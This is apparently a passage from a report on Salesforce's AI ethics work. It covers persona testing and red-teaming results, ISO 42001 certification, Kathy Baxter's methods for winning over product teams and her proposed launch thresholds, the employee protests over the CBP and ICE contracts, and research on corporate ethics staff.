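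Salesforce added what it calls employee trust testing for its customer-service agent. Employees from around the world invented detailed personas and talked to the agent in character, looking for bias and cultural insensitivity. They will probably notice things that a small group of specialists would miss. But an employee playing a customer knows how the software is supposed to work and doesn't need the refund they are asking for, so these tests only partly replace testing with the people the agent will serve.

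Salesforce published some results in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD hosts. By September 2024 it had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones. Testing before launch reduced toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35 per cent in one marketing feature. Work with a partner company reduced biased outputs in generated content from 69 per cent to 4 per cent. These are the most concrete results Salesforce has given for its reviews. The second is a large improvement, but Salesforce didn't publish the prompts, the number of outputs or the definition of bias, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. The 35 per cent reduction left about two-thirds of the bad outputs in place, and without the original rate, readers can't tell how common they still were.

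IT Brew's *What experts think about Agentforce’s data privacy* (2025) reported that customers had mixed views on the security of AI agents and on whether the agents could carry out key tasks.

In the same disclosure, Salesforce wrote that it does all its testing internally and before launch, though it also praised bug bounties, which pay people to report faults, for catching new harms after launch. Once a customer is using an agent, the customer owns the detailed record of what the agent does. Salesforce depends on customers to notice problems, which they can then report.

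Baxter addressed this stage in an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025). She argued that oversight has to move "from checkpoint to continuous governance", because agents act on their own and pass work to one another. An audit of one model before release can't show what a chain of agents will do later. She recommended fixed rules for what an agent must never do, such as leaking personal data. The agent would be free to plan within those rules, and people would be able to stop it and undo its actions. Its freedom should depend on the stakes, so an agent that restocks a warehouse could have more freedom than an agent that issues small loans in poor communities. For Salesforce's products, customers would do much of the continuous oversight, and Goldman acknowledged in her interview that the market for tools to log and monitor agents was still young.

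### What the ISO certificate covers

In October 2025 Salesforce announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run and improve its AI work. According to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* (2025), the certificate covers the company's AI platform, Agentforce (its software for AI agents) and Slack AI. It runs from 30 September 2025 to 29 September 2028, with annual surveillance audits.

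The certification is better evidence than Salesforce's own descriptions of its procedures, because an outside auditor had to agree that the procedures met the standard. But Salesforce claimed more than that in its announcement, telling customers that independent auditors had validated that its AI "is built and run with transparency and responsibility". ServiceNow, another business-software company, is more careful, specifying in a footnote that its certification is limited to the management system supporting its AI.

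An auditor of a management system checks whether a company has suitable procedures for tasks such as assessing risks, and whether it follows them. Certification doesn't establish that a particular agent gives accurate or unbiased answers, or that a customer has set it up sensibly. Baxter told Fiddler AI that harmless results from a bad process are "sheer luck", while a good process makes harm much less likely but can't rule it out. That is a fair argument for certifying the process. In her Montreal essay, she added that many organisations lack the staff or logging tools to apply the standard to complex systems of agents.

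Baxter advises purchasing staff to ask for the model card, including the model's known biases and test results, and to press for better answers before they buy. Even a good model card covers only the model, and an agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, the records it can read and the actions the customer lets it take. A business choosing an agent therefore needs evidence about the agent itself.

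## Influence over product teams and the power to stop a launch

After a review finds a problem, someone on the product team still has to spend time fixing it. In a Medium post from January 2019, five months into her job, Baxter described how hard it is to get that commitment. The post, which also appeared as Salesforce's *Creating the World We Want* (2019), was for people who might be the first ethicist at their company. She warned that nobody would tell them ethics didn't matter, but that they would get "lots of nodding heads" and then "radio silence", because colleagues who sincerely liked a proposal often had no money or engineers to spare for it.

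Silence is in some ways harder to deal with than opposition. An opponent gives reasons, and an ethicist can answer them.

### Getting past agreement

Baxter told Radical AI that audiences gasped at her early talks and then decided that nothing in them applied to sales software. They had a point, because the designer of a sales tool doesn't learn what to change from a talk about AI at its worst.

She concluded that people would support the work, but "you have to tell them how to come on board." So she began to tailor each talk to the product a team was building and to the jobs of the people attending, since a content writer can't do what an engineer does. On a lead-scoring product, an engineer might check whether any field is a proxy for sex, while a writer might work on how to explain a score on the screen.

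She also presented her requests as ways to apply values the company already held, which at the time were trust, customer success, innovation and equality. Helping customers find bias in their training data, for example, serves both customer success and equality. With this approach, an ethicist doesn't have to argue about moral philosophy with people who are trying to finish a release. But values this broad can conflict, because "customer success" can also justify giving a customer a feature that harms somebody else.

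Baxter thinks the work takes a calm temperament. When people feel that someone is threatening their values, she said, they react viscerally, the conversation stalls and the ethicist has damaged a relationship she will need later. She admired how her colleague Schlesinger could calm a room of people raising their voices in a couple of sentences. But an ethicist who depends on goodwill may soften an unwelcome finding to keep it.

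Allies made up for the small size of Baxter's team. Her former colleagues in Service Cloud and user experience began making her arguments, without being asked, in meetings she didn't attend. In her post, she attributed this to the trust they had built by working together earlier. Other groups then invited her to speak or consult. She also had support from above. She told Business Insider that even before she had the job, Socher would bring her into conversations with Benioff to comment on ethical implications.

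According to Salesforce, Baxter started by working with Einstein teams that already shared her enthusiasm. That was sensible because she needed early successes to show to others, but the teams most willing to talk to an ethicist may not be the ones with the riskiest products.

Her most practical advice was to use procedures that engineers already follow. At Salesforce, a team checks a "definition of ready" before starting a short development cycle and a "definition of done" before calling the work complete. A group of engineers added questions about ethical use to both. The questions then come up in every cycle, whether or not an ethicist is present, though a busy team can still answer them carelessly.

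### The two per cent case

Baxter's best example of persuasion working is the sentiment-analysis model, whose product manager happily gave up two per cent of its accuracy to remove a bias. She gave the example when Radical AI's hosts asked how to convince business people to fix a model even if the fix "lowers the bottom line". She answered that such decisions become "no brainers" in a company whose culture puts protecting people first.

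The case is informative about fixes that take little effort. The team found a clever remedy that Baxter says she hadn't thought of, so she didn't need to win an argument or even supply the answer. That is what she would want from a team that has absorbed her training. Apparently, no launch was at risk either.

It doesn't answer the hosts' question, because Baxter mentioned no loss of revenue. She also didn't say what the bias was, whether "two percent" meant percentage points, or how the model's errors would affect people. If it meant points, the model would misclassify about 20,000 more messages in every million. That may hardly matter in a monthly summary of customers' moods, but it matters more if the model is used to choose which complaints a person reads first.

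The decision would no longer be obvious if a fix reduced accuracy by 15 per cent, or if a large customer were waiting for a feature whose problem had no known fix. The product manager might still agree, but someone with more authority would probably decide.

### Goals, training and embedded ethicists

Persuading one manager at a time is slow, so Salesforce also tries to write ethics into its plans. By 2022 the company's own V2MOM planning document had included ethics and inclusion within its number one goal for several years. The ethicists used this to ask product leaders to put specific goals in their own teams' documents. The World Economic Forum gives four examples:

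- submit a product or feature for an ethics review
- publish a model card by the time a model becomes generally available
- ask the ethical AI team to assess how a model performs for groups such as different genders, ages or locations, and commit to mitigating any risks
- complete all of the company's online course on ethical and inclusive products

Any employee can look up whether a team has adopted such a goal and ask how it is going, which gives the ethicists more leverage than verbal agreement in a meeting. But a team could achieve three of the four goals without changing its product, since only the assessment by group includes a promise to fix something. The ethicists suggest goals and help write them, but the team's leader decides whether to adopt them.

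The published figures on training have a similar limitation. Besides the 4,900 new employees who attended an ethics session, more than 14,000 employees received the ethicists' newsletter and more than 1,300 had joined their Slack channel. These numbers measure reach, but a recipient may delete the newsletter, and a new engineer may forget the session by the time a risky feature is proposed. The Forum's account describes success as a culture in which teams with doubts request a consultation before going ahead. A count of those requests would be better evidence, but the account doesn't give one.

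It does describe one campaign with a visible result. The ethicists worked with groups representing Black and Latino employees to find harmful terms in Salesforce's code and technical documents, such as "master", and to choose replacements. An internal tool scanned for the terms and assigned them to engineers, who replaced thousands of instances. The replacements were easy to count and, as with the sentiment-analysis fix, the remedy was clear and no customer lost a feature.

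In the last stage of Baxter's maturity model, some ethicists work inside product teams. An embedded ethicist hears about a feature early in its design and knows the product well enough to give useful advice. But she may also have to criticise the work of close colleagues, so the central ethics group has to be strong enough to back her up.

The office reports on its progress to senior executives every quarter and meets a board committee that deals with privacy and ethical use. Directors can use the meetings to ask why a commitment has slipped, but there is no public information on whether they ever have.

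### Who can stop a launch

In her paper on the maturity model, Baxter argues that a company should not judge its ethicists by product launches or revenue, because someone whose bonus depends on a release will tend to find its risks acceptable. She says ethicists should be "neutral evaluators" who suffer no penalty for identifying a risk or trying to prevent a launch.

Salesforce doesn't seem to have published how it evaluates its ethicists. Being in the product organisation helps them find allies but makes independence harder, because they and the product teams ultimately report to the same leaders.

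Baxter does not oppose gatekeeping. She writes that it may, "regrettably", take "a few painful cases of blocking a launch" before teams agree to earlier reviews. A block would keep a harmful product off the market and show every other team that an ethicist's late objection can make them miss a release date. Some of a calm, helpful adviser's influence may therefore come from teams knowing that she could block a launch.

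Her more systematic proposal is the launch threshold, the minimum ethics score a product needs before release. Suppose a company decides that a lead-scoring model's error rates for men and women may differ by no more than three percentage points. A product manager can plan around that limit from the start, and an ethicist doesn't have to argue about fairness just before launch.

Baxter recognizes that people can manipulate metrics. In the lead-scoring example, a team could test on records it knows are easy, or measure sex and ignore age. She therefore advises against basing the decision solely on one measure, or even a few. The people who decide what is ready to launch should discuss the scores and understand them thoroughly.

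That advice is sound because a fixed threshold invites gaming, but it restores some of senior executives' discretion to accept a poor score. Baxter's paper leaves open who would make that decision and whether an ethicist could overrule it. At Salesforce today, an unresolved ethics bug can delay a launch, but the company hasn't said who may waive one, and it doesn't seem to have published a case in which its ethicists stopped a product.

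The lines of authority are much clearer for rules on what customers may do. An employee can raise a concern through Slack, email or a confidential portal. The policy staff judge how urgent it is and investigate if no existing rule covers it. They ask how directly Salesforce's technology is linked to the harm, how strongly the use conflicts with the company's values, and whether acting would reduce the harm. They also consider the law and what other technology companies are doing. A subcommittee of the Ethical Use Advisory Council then comments on their recommendation, usually over several meetings.

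The council includes front-line employees, executives and outside experts, and Salesforce pays the outsiders and the more junior employees for their time. The council has only an advisory role. As of 2022, its advice shaped a recommendation to the company's co-chief executives, who made the final decision. This process led to the ban on customers selling semi-automatic weapons through Salesforce's software.

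### The border-agency contract

In March 2018 Salesforce announced that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) would use three of its products to modernise recruitment, "manage border activities" and deal with the public online, according to HSToday. In June, while the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the border, more than 650 employees sent Benioff a letter asking him to re-examine the contract. They appealed to the company's own values, the method that Baxter would recommend six months later. "We believe that our core value of Equality is at stake," they wrote, according to Fortune (2018).

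Benioff refused. Fortune reported that in a memo to employees he called the separations immoral and said he had written to the White House urging an end to them, but argued that Salesforce's software wasn't involved. Salesforce offered $250,000 to RAICES, a Texas charity that gives legal help to immigrants. RAICES turned the money down because the company wouldn't end the contract. The charity's director, Jonathan Ryan, told KQED that the software was the agency's "operational backbone" and therefore supported its policies.

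The disagreement was about how directly the technology was linked to the harm, which became one of the questions in the policy staff's framework. The head of the company had already given his answer, and the framework would not have settled the disagreement because careful people could answer the question differently. Software that helps an agency recruit officers does not itself separate parents from their children, but the agency needs officers to carry out its policies.

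The employees got the Office of Ethical and Humane Use instead of the change they had asked for. Benioff said that before the protest "we didn't have a way to have the conversation, and now we do." The office was a lasting change, and much of Salesforce's ethics work since then has gone through it.

A similar dispute over Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, began in October 2025. The New York Times obtained a five-page Salesforce memo, dated 26 August, offering to help ICE nearly triple its workforce by hiring 10,000 officers and agents. Other documents included a list of possible ICE contracts and a presentation on how AI could help the agency analyse tips from the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch*. KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy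 over ICE* reported that Salesforce told the Times it couldn't comment on the documents but didn't dispute their authenticity. Salesforce had also worked with ICE under earlier administrations.

Employees circulated petitions that month. In February 2026 Benioff asked international staff at a company event to stand, then joked that ICE agents were in the building to monitor them. 404 Media's *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees* quotes an employee who wrote on Slack that "the room groaned". More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter demanding that he give up any business with ICE, more than twice as many as signed in 2018. Salesforce didn't respond to HR Brew's request for comment for *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026).

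By late summer, pressure was also coming from outside the company. Madrid-Lilly (2026) reported in *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action* that more than 630 people and Buddhist congregations had signed a letter asking Benioff to end the company's ICE contracts. About 100 protesters gathered outside Salesforce's annual conference on 15 September. Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the company had dropped its potential business with ICE.

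Neither dispute directly tests Baxter's work, because she reviews AI products and these were decisions about a customer. A launch threshold wouldn't have helped either, because recruitment software could pass every test for bias and still help an agency hire people for work that Salesforce's employees consider wrong. Salesforce doesn't appear to have said whether the ethicists or the council saw the ICE pitch before it went out.

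The disputes are still the best evidence of what happens when acting on an ethical objection would cost Salesforce a lot of money. The Washington Examiner describes the US government as Salesforce's biggest customer, with contracts worth billions of dollars. Gun shops were presumably worth much less. In 2018, organised employees made a clear request and appealed to company values. Salesforce created a new department in response, but the employees didn't get the decision they wanted on the contract.

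### Studies of corporate ethics staff

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) report many of the same obstacles at other companies. They interviewed Silicon Valley "ethics owners", their term for employees responsible for ethics across a company. They found that these employees had to work within the beliefs they were supposed to question: that talented engineers can work out ethics for themselves, that technical fixes will solve social problems, and that ethics has to be compatible with profit. Baxter's advice to use existing values and processes gets an ethicist into product discussions, but it may similarly limit what she can say in them.

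Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, as Baxter did for 18 months, and it often didn't count in their performance reviews. This supports Baxter's view that a company has to change how it evaluates employees.

The closest comparison is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), for which Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 people working on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethics when everyone was working towards a launch, and to show results in companies that reward what they can measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. This is a serious weakness in a strategy built on allies, because a reorganisation can quickly undo years of work.

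Ali and colleagues also found that people who raise ethical problems take a personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised groups. Baxter has some experience of this. She told Radical AI that early in her career at Oracle, older male administrators assumed she was a diversity hire and spoke to her slowly in small words, so she worked to lose her Southern accent. Staying calm may be a good technique for an ethicist, but colleagues expect more calm from some people than from others before they will listen.

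These interview studies are small, and people frustrated with their employers may have been more willing to take part, so the studies can't establish how often ethicists fail. But unlike Baxter, who usually speaks for Salesforce, the interviewees weren't speaking for their companies, and better communication alone won't remove the obstacles they described.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, took a more drastic position in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff to quit the laboratories that build the most advanced AI. He was not writing about Salesforce, whose ethicists worry about different risks, such as an unfair lead score or an agent that makes false promises. If they quit, they would lose the chance to fix such problems, and the product would probably launch anyway. But an ethicist who stays also lends her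 reputation to the company's other decisions, including sales that she has no power to stop.
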